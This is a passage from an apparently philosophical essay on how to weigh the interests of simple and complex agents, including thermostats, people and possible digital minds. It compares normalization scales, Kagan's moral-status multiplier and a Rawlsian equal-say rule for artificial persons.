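Whichever requirement we choose, an agent either meets it or doesn't. The thermostat probably doesn't, so it is left out of the sum. Under range normalization, a simple one-goal agent that qualifies still has the same total stake as a sophisticated agent with 100 goals, so its goal counts 100 times as much as each of the other agent's goals. Complexity may help an agent qualify, but it has no further effect on the agent's status, so it isn't counted twice.

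### Multiplying by status

Shelly Kagan counts the interests of simple agents but gives them less weight. As Shulman and Bostrom describe his view, we should multiply the weight of an interest by the moral status of whoever has it, and that status depends on psychological attributes and potentials. Kagan doesn't think moral standing requires consciousness. He imagines a civilization of unconscious robots that make art and have families. A scientist has captured a small robot and is about to cut it open when its mother begs for its life. Kagan thinks it would plainly be wrong for the scientist to go on, and concludes that agency is enough for moral standing.

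Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong but thinks we are responding to the mother's apparent emotions, since breaking up a company doesn't upset us in this way, even though a company may also be an agent. Mogensen also warns against relying heavily on the case, because it is hard to imagine strong emotions without imagining conscious ones.

A multiplier works with any of the scales. Suppose the person with 100 goals has ten times the thermostat's status. The thermostat's goal counts 1.

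| Scale | Person's total stake before the multiplier | After the multiplier | Weight of each of the person's goals after the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range normalization | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Variance normalization | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| Every goal counts 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

Under range normalization, the thermostat's goal still outweighs any nine of the person's goals combined. The person would need more than 100 times the thermostat's status for any one of their goals to outweigh it.

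The table also shows when complexity could count twice. Range normalization cancels out the number of goals, so complexity raises the person's total stake only through status. On the other two scales, having more goals raises the total stake, and the status multiplier raises it again. This is double counting only if the person's status is higher because they have more goals. Rosa gained three interests when she took up chess, singing and Welsh, but it would be odd to say that her moral status rose. If status depends on capacities she already had, such as the ability to reflect on what she wants, the two factors measure different things.

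An agent with lower status can also have more goals. Suppose a thermostat with a status of 1 controls 100 rooms independently, and a mathematician with a status of 10 cares only about proving one theorem. Under range normalization, the mathematician's total stake is ten times the thermostat's. Under variance normalization, both have a stake of 10. If every goal counts 1, the thermostat's stake is 100 and the mathematician's is 10. So multiplying by status can still give absurd results when the scale gives agents more weight for having more goals.

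Emotion could also count twice. Shulman and Bostrom treat emotional signs as evidence of how strong a preference is. If the capacity for emotion also raises an agent's status, emotion could increase both the strength of its preferences and the multiplier applied to them.

A multiplier above zero also can't solve the problem of copies. To keep a trillion copies of the virus from outweighing eight billion people, each copy's status would have to be less than 0.008 of a person's, and a thousand times less if there were a thousand times as many copies. Some philosophers hold that nothing can have a higher status than a human being, but Kagan thinks something could. If he is right, a digital mind could outweigh people through its status, even though equal say stops it from doing so through the strength of its preferences.

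### Equal say as a way to settle conflicts

Another response is to keep equal say as a rule for settling conflicts but deny that it measures how much anyone matters. The thermostat's 1 and the person's 1 would then represent only their shares in a decision, as votes do under one person, one vote.

This removes a misleading interpretation of the numbers, but the planner would still heat the room even though 99 of the person's goals would go unmet. Giving agents an equal say requires a rule about which agents count, just as an election requires a rule about who can vote. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) discusses a possible rule, based on the philosopher John Rawls's political conception of the person. Rawls thought that someone is a full and equal member of society if they have two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, and the other is the ability to form and revise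 their own idea of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither requires sentience, so an AI system could in principle be a person without having any experiences. They don't think that current systems have these powers, or that future ones will acquire them unless developers deliberately build them in.

The thermostat has neither power. The one-goal agent that cares about the lighthouse probably has neither, if caring about the lighthouse is all it can do. The mathematician has both, because someone who wants only one thing can still be able to reconsider it. Under an equal-say rule, the mathematician would then have the same say as someone with 100 goals. Exceeding the threshold for these powers wouldn't give anyone extra weight, so complexity would count at most once, by raising an agent's total stake if the chosen scale lets stakes grow with the number of goals.

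Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think it would be hard to justify giving artificial persons the same rights as human ones, because the two would differ in what makes each the same individual over time, what they need to continue existing, and why they cooperate. Copying is a particular problem for equal say. If each copy got its own say, an artificial person could win any dispute by making enough copies of itself.

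A threshold also leaves out beings that clearly matter. A dog lacks what Rawls calls a sense of justice, but it can suffer. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that sentience might explain our obligations to animals, which would mean weighing a dog's interests in some way other than giving it a say.

Mogensen discusses David Chalmers's "philosophical Vulcans", who are conscious and have serious moral and intellectual goals but never feel pleasure, pain or any other emotion. Mogensen thinks that achieving their goals wouldn't benefit them the way satisfying a desire can benefit us, but that we might still owe them respect. If that respect included an equal say, a Vulcan could have as much influence over a decision as a person who would suffer from it, even though no outcome would make the Vulcan feel better or worse.
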